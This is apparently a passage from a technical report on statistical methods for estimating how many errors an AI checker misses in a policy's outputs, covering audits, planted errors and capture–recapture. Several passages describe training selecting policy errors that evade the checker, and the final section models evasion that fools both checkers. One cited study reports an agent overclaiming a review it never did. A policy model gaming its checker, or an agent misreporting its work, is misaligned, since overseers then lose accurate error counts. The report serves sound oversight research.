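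A low v therefore doesn't show that the checker is good. If a policy is wrong 3% of the time, a checker that flags nothing has a v of 3%, the same as the checker with 79% recall. Lawyers call this rate *elusion* when it refers to relevant documents that a search missed, and Grossman and Cormack warn against quoting it alone. If 1% of documents are relevant, a reviewer who rejects every document has an elusion of 1%.

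### How many outputs to audit

The 95% confidence interval for v is about 1.6% to 5.6% before training and 2.3% to 6.9% after. The intervals overlap heavily, but they affect the conclusions differently.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors | 143–504 | 221–659 |
| True errors | 1,143–1,504 | 621–1,059 |
| Recall | 66–87% | 38–64% |

The intervals for true errors don't overlap, and neither do those for recall, so the developer can be fairly confident that the policy makes fewer errors and that the checker catches a smaller share of them. The best estimate is that hidden errors rose by 114, but this rise is unproven because the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 160 to a rise of about 390.

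To distinguish two error rates v₁ and v₂, the auditor needs roughly this many outputs from each checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [v₁(1 − v₁) + v₂(1 − v₂)] / (v₁ − v₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% *power*). Distinguishing a hidden error rate of 3% from one of 4% takes about 5,300 outputs per checkpoint, more than half of those that passed. Distinguishing 3% from 6% takes about 750, and 3% from 9% about 240. An audit of 300 outputs can therefore detect a tripling of hidden errors but will usually miss a modest rise.

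Grossman and Cormack criticise a common rule in legal work that a sample of about 2,400 gives a margin of error of 2%. That margin is two percentage points, which is as large as the quantity being estimated if only 2% of items are of the kind being counted. An exact calculation gives a narrower interval, from 1.48% to 2.65% for 48 such items in a sample of 2,400, but the estimate is still uncertain by about 30%.

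Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 claims sampled from 300 answers usually carry more information than 300 claims sampled from ten.

### Finding no errors

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a share v of passed outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − v)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when v is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper limit on v with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, up to 1% of passed outputs could still be wrong. At the later checkpoint in the example, there could be up to 96 hidden errors, and the checker's recall could be as low as 81% even though the estimate from the sample is 100%.

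For a sample of 1,600 with none found, Grossman and Cormack give an upper limit of 0.23%, and the rule of three gives 0.19%. Their limit is higher because it is the top of a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at that end instead of the rule of three's 5%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search systems have a perverse incentive to use small samples, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed document and so makes the system look better. Webber also found that estimates of recall can be too high on average. In one of his examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000. Its recall is 25%, but samples of 100 from each group give an average estimate of 31%. About one in twenty such samples would contain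 no missed documents and give an estimate of 100%.

The usual formula for a confidence interval, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, works badly when the sample contains few errors. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, intervals that should have contained the true recall 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time, and one for a real search had an upper limit of 107%. He recommends estimating a range of plausible error counts separately for the flagged and passed groups, then drawing a pair of counts many times, calculating recall for each pair and taking the middle 95% of the results. Intervals calculated this way contained the true recall as often as intended.

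### Sampling some outputs more heavily

Most passed outputs are correct, so an auditor who checks a simple random sample spends most of their time on correct outputs. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the passed outputs into groups, samples the more suspicious groups more heavily, and multiplies the error rate found in each group by that group's size.

Suppose a second, cheaper verifier marks 1,000 of the 9,600 passed outputs as suspicious. The auditor judges 90 of these and finds 22 errors, then judges 210 of the other 8,600 and finds 3. The estimated number of hidden errors is

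1,000 × 22/90 + 8,600 × 3/210 ≈ 244 + 123 = 367

Treating the 300 outputs as one random sample would give 25/300 × 9,600 = 800, more than twice as many, because the sample contains far too many suspicious outputs.

If the true error rates are 25% in the suspicious group and about 1.6% in the rest, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 87 hidden errors. A simple random sample of 300 has a standard error of 109, and reducing that to 87 would take a sample of about 470. The improvement is modest because the large group contributes most of the uncertainty. Skipping that group would leave out the errors that both automated judges missed.

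Almost any signal can serve as the suspicion score. Gulati and Wunder compared a model's stated confidence in its answers with a probe of its internal activations. If reviewers had time to check only 5% of answers, those guided by the probe would have seen between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than those guided by stated confidence, depending on the model and dataset. Probes trained on one dataset did worse on another. This matters less for a stratified audit than for a filter, because a poor score makes the audit's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the auditor samples every group at random.

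Claims that the checker couldn't judge should form their own group. The audit also needs to include claims that the extractor dropped, so the auditor has to read some whole answers. Grossman and Cormack show how losses multiply over successive stages. If an extractor keeps 85% of wrong claims and the checker catches 85% of those, together they flag only 72% of the wrong claims, although each stage looks fairly good by itself.

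When flagged outputs also need auditing, the developer must decide how to divide the auditor's time between the flagged and passed groups. In Webber's calculations, drawing 20% of the sample from the flagged group and 80% from the passed group produced nearly the narrowest intervals for recall over a range of cases. Grossman and Cormack add that reviewers should judge both groups in one shuffled pile, without knowing which group an item came from, because knowing influences their verdicts. Outputs from before and after training should go into the same pile for the same reason.

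### Correcting the measured rate

Auditing every checkpoint is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse a recall figure from an earlier audit, or get one from planted errors. If every claim is checkable, the identity for the measured error rate reduces to

m = f + (s − f)·e

where e is the true error rate and f the false-alarm rate. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

e = (m − f)/(s − f)

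This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It is undefined when s equals f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also assumes that the judge does better than chance. But *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula works even for a test that does worse than chance, as long as its error rates are known.

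The result depends heavily on whether the recall figure is current. Suppose f is 1% and the measured rate falls from 17% to 9%. With a recall of 81% at both checkpoints, the estimates are

(17% − 1%)/(81% − 1%) = 20%

(9% − 1%)/(81% − 1%) = 10%

and the policy makes half as many errors. If recall has meanwhile fallen to 41%, the second estimate should be

(9% − 1%)/(41% − 1%) = 20%

and the policy makes as many errors as before. With a fixed s and f, the corrected rate always falls by the same proportion as m − f. The correction changes the scale of the developer's chart but can't show that errors have become harder to catch.

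Recall therefore has to be measured again on each checkpoint's own errors. Errors saved from an earlier checkpoint show only how the checker handles mistakes the policy used to make, and training may have selected for different ones. A fresh audit of passed outputs gives both the current recall and the number of hidden errors, so the audited outputs need no correction. The measured recall can then be used to correct the error rate on a much larger set from the same checkpoint.

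Fiedler shows that a recall figure measured on one model can fail badly on another, even without training. On the biology questions described earlier, the two judges' raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma about 12 percentage points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference.

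Using separate error rates for each model removed that bias, but made the estimates too imprecise to tell us much. With one judge, the estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The formula divides by s − f, which was close to zero for that judge on Gemma's answers, so small errors in the inputs caused enormous errors in the estimate.

Fiedler suggests checking whether s − f differs between the models before using the same figure for them. That check can catch large differences but not small ones. On mathematics questions, the judges showed no clear difference between the models, which were almost equally accurate. Yet with one judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded a tie.

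Even a good test can leave a corrected estimate very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test had a recall of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, so the corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the false-alarm rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV. When errors are rare, the correct outputs used to calibrate a test matter as much as the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues propose a way to choose how many of each to label to make the interval around the estimate as short as possible.

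The formula can also produce impossible values. If a developer measured f at 5% early in training and m has since fallen to 3%, the estimated error rate is negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that this happens often in disease surveys. A negative estimate may be sampling noise, but it can also be a useful warning. In this case the false-alarm rate has probably fallen since it was measured, perhaps because the policy has learned to use the format the checker accepts.

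*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval for the corrected rate in Rogan and Gladen's paper performs poorly, and that several alternatives treat the test's error rates as if they were known exactly. A *bootstrap* avoids both problems by resampling the data, including the data used to measure recall, and repeating the calculation thousands of times.

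*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and checked its verdicts on 164 pairs whose answers were known. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, resampling whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes constant error rates across all the pairs. That assumption is more plausible there than in training, where the policy learns from the verdicts.

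### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) also combines a few trusted judgments with many cheap ones, but doesn't use a recall figure. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The auditor judges a random sample of all outputs, flagged and passed, and the estimated error rate is

checker's rate on all outputs + (auditor's rate on the sample − checker's rate on the sample)

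Suppose the checker flags 4.0% of the 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 500, the auditor finds 42 errors (8.4%), and the checker had flagged 22 outputs (4.4%). The estimated error rate is 4.0% + (8.4% − 4.4%) = 8.0%. The auditor's judgments alone would give 8.4%, but the sample contains slightly too many flagged outputs, and so probably too many errors.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the checker's contribution by a weight:

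auditor's rate on the sample + λ·(checker's rate on all outputs − checker's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the checker. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a less informative checker gets less weight.

The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* show how much this improves the precision of the estimate. Suppose 8% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the checker raises no false alarms and the auditor judges 500 outputs. The table gives the standard error of the estimated error rate in percentage points. In the last column, all 500 audited outputs come from those that passed, while in the other columns they are a random sample of all 10,000.

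| Checker's recall | Auditor alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | Passed outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 3.90 | 1.16 | 1.15 |

At 50% recall, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the checker, and at 10% it is three times worse. PPI never does worse than the auditor alone in this table, but it helps least when recall is very low, because the checker's verdicts then contain little information about errors. Sampling only passed outputs does best at every recall level because, with no false alarms, every flagged output is already known to be an error.

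*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts and large random samples, no method does better than PPI++ with the best weight. That estimate is essentially the one described at the start, which measures the error rate separately among flagged and passed outputs and weights each rate by the size of its group. PPI is more useful when the checker gives graded scores, or when a developer already has judgments on a random sample of all outputs.

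Language-model judges may add less than developers hope. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot responses with people's on about 55,000 pairs and found that they agreed on 68.34%. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people and using the judge's verdicts only there.

PPI still requires judgments on the current policy's outputs. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ used separate judgments for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of the true 4.8. PPI also usually assumes that the developer chose the sample without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that relax this assumption. A developer who audits until the result looks good, or who audits more of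 whatever produced errors last time, needs one of these extensions.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

All of these estimates treat the auditor's verdicts as the truth. If the auditor has a recall of a on the errors that the checker passed, and a false-alarm rate of b, the share of passed outputs it calls wrong is

a·v + b(1 − v)

False alarms distort the estimate most when hidden errors are rare. With b at 2% and no misses, a true rate of 3% is measured as 4.9%, and a true rate of 1% as 3%. False alarms take little work to remove. The auditor in the opening example called only 9 and 12 outputs wrong, so a second expert could recheck each one closely in far less time than it took to judge the 300.

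The auditor's misses are harder to correct, because finding them would mean rechecking everything it accepted. Grossman and Cormack cite research in which people reviewing legal documents found 59.3% of the relevant ones on average. If the auditor caught only 60% of the errors in the later sample, the sample contained 20 errors rather than the 12 it found, which is 6.7% of the outputs sampled. The estimated number of hidden errors would then rise from 384 to 640, and the checker's estimated recall would fall from 51% to 38%. When most of an auditor's mistakes are misses, its results therefore give a lower bound on hidden errors and an upper bound on the checker's recall.

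The estimate depends on the auditor's recall on errors that the checker missed. This is likely to be lower than the auditor's recall on errors in general, especially if the auditor and the checker are both language models that tend to miss similar errors.

Comparing two lower bounds doesn't give a reliable trend either. Suppose the auditor had found 6 errors in the later sample instead of 12. The estimate of hidden errors would have fallen from 270 to 192. But if the auditor caught 90% of the errors in the sample before training and only 50% after, the actual number would have risen from 300 to 384.

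## Estimating undetected errors from planted errors and overlapping checkers

Auditing passed outputs takes a lot of expert time. A developer can reduce that time by planting known errors and counting how many the checker catches, or by having two checkers examine the same outputs and comparing what they find. With either method, someone still has to confirm that the flagged errors are real, but there are usually far fewer flags than passed outputs.

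### Planting known errors

Suppose a developer inserts 100 errors into a set of answers. The checker flags 90 of them, along with 45 errors that the policy made itself. If the checker catches the policy's errors as often as the planted ones, the policy made

45 / 0.9 = 50 errors

and the checker missed 5.

The practice of planting errors comes from software testing, where it is called error seeding. *DeepBugs* (2018) describes a tool that finds bugs using the names in a program, and measures the tool's recall on a very large number of artificial bugs. The paper notes that this assumes every seeded bug is a real one, and separately reports a manual inspection of the tool's warnings about existing code.

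If nobody has confirmed the flags, the estimate also has to allow for false alarms. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) multiplies the number of flagged tokens by the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and divides the result by its recall.

Planted errors can also reveal failures that happen before the checker judges anything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed a backlog of software issues containing three planted defects. The model found none and never opened 495 of the 519 files, including the ones that held two of the defects. Errors planted in whole answers can similarly show whether an extractor drops the claims that contain them.

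The estimate of 50 errors depends on the checker catching the policy's own errors at the same rate as the planted ones. If it catches only 30% of the policy's own errors, the 45 it flagged imply a total of 45/0.3 = 150, so it missed 105 errors rather than 5.

Planting more errors wouldn't help with this, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong estimate. With 90 of 100 planted errors caught, the 95% confidence interval for recall on planted errors is about 82% to 95%, which gives an estimate of 47 to 55 natural errors. Like Fiedler's study, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against applying a judge's error rates from one system to another.

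### How planted errors differ from the policy's own

The easiest way to plant an error is to change a number or reverse a statement in a correct answer. The unchanged text often contradicts the error. A policy's own errors may fit the rest of the answer much better, as the strong solvers' errors often did in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

Training can widen the difference between planted errors and the policy's own errors, because it selects for policy errors that the checker misses but leaves the planted ones unchanged. A checker could keep catching 90% of the planted errors throughout training while the share of the policy's errors it catches falls from 90% to 30%.

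Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, in which case the method overestimates the number of errors. Before training, it is difficult to tell whether the estimate will be too high or too low. A checker's recall can vary widely even among natural errors. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4 detected errors reasonably well on one of three tasks but had very low recall on the other two.

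### Errors planted in scientific papers

Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, shows how much the result depends on the type of error planted. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers as text alone or with the figures. A review counted as catching an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong.

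With an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%. The table shows detection rates under the ordinary request.

| Type of error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as "significantly outperforms" with p = 0.08 | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
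| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors | 18% | 14% | 11% | 6% |

Some of the errors changed the description of a figure, and neither model reliably checked these descriptions against the figures. Providing the figures lowered detection overall.

Alharbi used the planted errors to test the reviewers, not to estimate how many mistakes the original papers contained. Such an estimate would have depended heavily on which types of error were planted. Suppose Pixtral, reading text only, had found 30 genuine mistakes. Dividing 30 by its recall for invalid statistical claims would give an estimated total of 45 mistakes. Using its recall for contradictory numbers would give 83, and using its overall recall would give 167. Its recall for reversed trends was zero, so that category would give no estimate.

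To make every error detectable, Alharbi kept the evidence that contradicted it elsewhere in the text or in a figure. A policy's own errors may leave no such evidence, so even these low detection rates could be too high for them. However, the models are not recent, and stronger reviewers might do much better. Pixtral also proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged which errors the reviews had caught. This could have affected the comparison with Qwen, although a human check of 63 of Pixtral's judgments agreed with 92.1% of them.

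### Planting more realistic errors

The most realistic errors to plant are the current policy's own. Experts can read a sample of its outputs, collect the mistakes they find, and either insert them into other answers or use the original answers as a test set. They need to choose the sample without regard to the checker's verdicts, because if they collect errors only from flagged outputs, the checker has already caught every error in the test and its recall will look perfect.

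Finding errors this way takes as much work as an ordinary audit, but the developer can reuse the errors to compare checkers or to see whether a change to the checker's instructions helps. The developer still needs to replace them as the policy changes.

An easier way to get test errors is to give the policy questions with known answers, let it answer as usual, and collect its wrong answers. These mistakes are natural, but they may not be typical of the ones it makes on open-ended questions.

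*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Some are a model's own mistakes on questions chosen because they were difficult for models. Others come from prompting a model to introduce a flaw, after which experts reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions themselves.

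Recchia and colleagues also test whether a checker that rejects a solution identifies the actual flaw. A checker that rejects an answer for the wrong reason hasn't found the planted error, and counting that rejection as a catch would overstate recall and underestimate the number of undetected errors.

The planted errors should also have roughly the same mix of types as the policy's errors. If an audit suggests that 70% of the policy's errors are omissions and 30% are wrong numbers, the developer can measure recall on each type and weight the results by those shares, but this can't correct for a type that nobody thought to plant.

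### Estimating errors from overlap

Planting errors works like marking fish to estimate how many are in a lake. A biologist marks and releases 100 fish, then catches 135, of which 90 have marks. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the lake holds about 100 × 135/90 = 150 fish, including 50 unmarked ones. The first example uses the same numbers, with planted errors as the marked fish.

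The method is called *capture–recapture*. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark, and Lincoln developed it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. It also works without planted errors, because the errors one checker finds can serve as the marked ones when a second checker examines the same outputs.

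Suppose there are N errors. Checker 1 finds n1 of them, checker 2 finds n2, and both find m12. If the checkers work independently and every error is equally easy to find, the chance that both find an error is the product of their separate chances:

m12/N = (n1/N) × (n2/N)

Solving for N gives the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*:

N = n1·n2/m12

If the first checker finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 60 × 50/30 = 100 errors. Together, the checkers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, which leaves about 20 that neither found.

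The overlap also gives each checker's recall. The first checker found 30 of the second's 50 errors, so its recall is 60%, and the second found 30 of the first's 60, so its recall is 50%. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that counts from a single inspector can't separate the number of defects from the inspector's chance of detecting each one. Counts from two independent inspectors can provide estimates of both.

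Gadrich and Katriel describe the method as widely used in software testing. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, researchers had studied it as a way to decide whether to inspect a software document again, but no earlier study had compared the estimates with the actual number of defects left. The paper therefore tests the models on data from real inspections.

The formula breaks down with small numbers. If the checkers have no errors in common, it divides by zero. Chapman's version, from 1951, avoids this:

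N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m12 + 1) − 1

For the example, it gives 61 × 51/31 − 1 = 99.4. Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's estimate is often too low. If every possible total is equally likely beforehand, they show that the average number of missed items is

(n1 − m12 + 1)(n2 − m12 + 1)/(m12 − 2)

which is 23 here, with a standard deviation of 9. The difference is much larger if the checkers find only 6 and 5 errors, with 3 in common. Chapman's formula then gives 1.5 missed errors and Webster and Kemp's gives 12. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the assumptions behind the formula.

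The developer also has to decide when two checkers have found the same error, which isn't always obvious if they describe it differently. Missed matches make the estimate too high: if the developer recognises only 24 of the 30 shared errors, it rises from 100 to 125. False alarms that only one checker raises also inflate the estimate, so someone needs to confirm that the flagged items are errors before calculating it.

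### Errors that both checkers miss

The independence assumption usually fails in the other direction, because some errors are easier to find and both checkers tend to find those. Suppose a policy makes 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones. Each checker finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and the two checkers work independently within each group.

| | Checker 1 finds | Checker 2 finds | Both find | Estimate |
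|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Hard errors | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| All errors together | 100 | 100 | 82 | 122 |

The combined estimate is only 122, although there are 200 errors. The two checkers find more errors in common than they would if all errors were equally easy to find, so m12 is too large and the estimate too small. Estimating each group separately corrects this if the developer can tell easy errors from hard ones, but the estimate for the hard group is unreliable because it depends on a single shared error.

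No grouping helps with errors that neither checker can detect. In the earlier example, the checkers found 60 and 50 errors with 30 in common, and the estimate was 100. If there were also 60 errors that neither could detect, the counts and the estimate would stay the same, but the true number would be 160. The checkers would have missed 80 errors rather than the estimated 20, and the first checker's recall would be 37.5% rather than the estimated 60%.

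Random selection can replace one of the checkers. If experts read a random quarter of the outputs and find all 40 errors in it, the first checker will have flagged about 15 of them. The formula then gives 60 × 40/15 = 160, because an error's chance of being in the experts' sample doesn't depend on how hard the error is to detect.

### A test with known flaws

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains figures that can be used to test the estimate. The researchers gave eight language-model agents 265 code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change contained a known security flaw, and an agent received credit only if it explained the cause.

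GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

202 × 148/144 ≈ 208

Together, the two models found 206 different flaws. The estimate implies that they missed about 2, but they actually missed 59. The models are a poor pair for this purpose because they come from the same company and ran in the same software. Even so, a developer could not have told from the three counts that the estimate was wrong.

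Three of the best agents together found 238 flaws, a fourth brought the total to 241, and all eight found 242. Another 23 flaws went undetected, though a developer who saw the total level off might have concluded that hardly any were left. If the agents had worked independently, Yang and colleagues would have expected fewer than one flaw to escape all eight. Similarly, all nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Yang and colleagues caution that some of the 23 may reflect grading criteria that were hard to satisfy.

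A different method found more flaws. When Claude Opus 5.5 ran in a program designed for security reviews, it found 6 of the 22 remaining flaws it was tested on, though it also reported many more possible problems and cost about ten times as much per review. Flaws that one group of checkers can't detect may therefore be detectable by another group.

### What more checkers can repair

A third checker can show that errors differ in how easy they are to find. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers search 1,000 submissions for acceptable papers, and human experts confirm 120 of their finds. Of these, each reviewer finds 30 that the other two miss, each pair finds 6 that the third misses, and all three find 12. The same calculation would work for errors.

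If the developer uses only the first two reviewers, each has found 54 papers, with 18 in common. The estimate is 54 × 54/18 = 162, and the three reviewers have already found 120. Chang and Zhang instead look only at the papers that the third reviewer missed. Among these, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. The number that all three missed is then at least

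30 × 30/6 = 150

which makes the total at least 270. The papers that the third reviewer also found were mostly easy ones, and they had inflated the overlap between the other two.

Chang and Zhang prove that this figure is a lower bound if the reviewers' finds are positively correlated or independent among the papers that the others missed. It can't give an upper bound, because there may be any number of acceptable papers that none of the three reviewers could find. In the example, the reviewers found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. If all 800 papers that nobody nominated were acceptable, they found only 13%.

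Other models describe how much easier some items are to find than others, or use the numbers of items found once and twice to estimate how many nobody found. They can correct for errors that are hard to find, since these still turn up occasionally. But errors that no checker can detect never turn up, so the data look the same whether there are none or a thousand. Chang and Zhang note that determining how many items nobody found requires some assumption, however many checkers there are.

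They also compare two ways of using funding for 200 more expert reviews in their example. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 acceptable papers. Auditing a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated would find at least 36 on average if the lower bound holds, and would also estimate the number missed without assuming anything about the reviewers. The audit would use nearly all 200 expert reviews, whereas with a fourth reviewer, experts would need to read only that reviewer's new nominations.

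### Use with language models

Researchers have published very little on using capture–recapture to count undetected errors in language-model outputs. Chang and Zhang's example is invented, and Yang and colleagues did not themselves make the estimate above, which is based on their counts.

Two papers use similar estimators to count things other than errors. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) combines a keyword search with a meaning-based classifier to find markets of a certain kind in a sample of 2,000. The two methods flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, and Chapman's formula gave an estimated total of 91. The paper warns that this is probably too low because the methods are positively correlated, and uses it only to diagnose how the searches fail. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses estimators of this family to judge how many distinct items remain to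 be drawn from a language model.

Evidence from bug finding suggests that repeated runs of one model are an especially poor choice for a pair of checkers. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Within the same type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. An estimate of the total number of bugs based on two runs would therefore be roughly a sixth of one based on a run and the maintainers' list.

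The larger estimate may also be wrong. Agents more often reported local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs. If two checkers specialise in different errors, they can find fewer errors in common than independent checkers would, which makes the estimate too high.

### After training against a checker

Planting errors requires only one checker, but assumes that the checker catches planted and natural errors equally often. Capture–recapture avoids this assumption by using natural errors, but it needs two checkers that don't miss the same errors. After training, these can be the checker used in the reward and a held-out verifier.

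Suppose the policy makes 100 errors both before and after training, and the checker always catches 60% of planted errors. The verifier catches half of the errors it can detect. Training changes 60 of the errors so the checker can no longer detect them.

| | Found by the checker | Found by the verifier | Found by both | Estimate from planted errors | Estimate from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
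| Before training | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| After, 60 errors hidden from the checker only | 24 | 50 | 12 | 40 | 100 |
| After, 60 errors hidden from both | 24 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 40 |

The estimate from planted errors falls to 40 in both cases because it follows the number of flags. It would not reveal the evasion unless the developer replaced the planted errors with new ones from the current policy.

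The overlap estimate stays correct when the errors are hidden only from the checker. The verifier still finds half of all errors, and the share of those that the checker also flagged falls with the checker's recall, from 60% to 24%. When the errors are hidden from both, the overlap estimate also falls to 40, and both methods show an improvement that didn't happen. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the verifier does more than read the answers, for example by running the code or looking up the sources.
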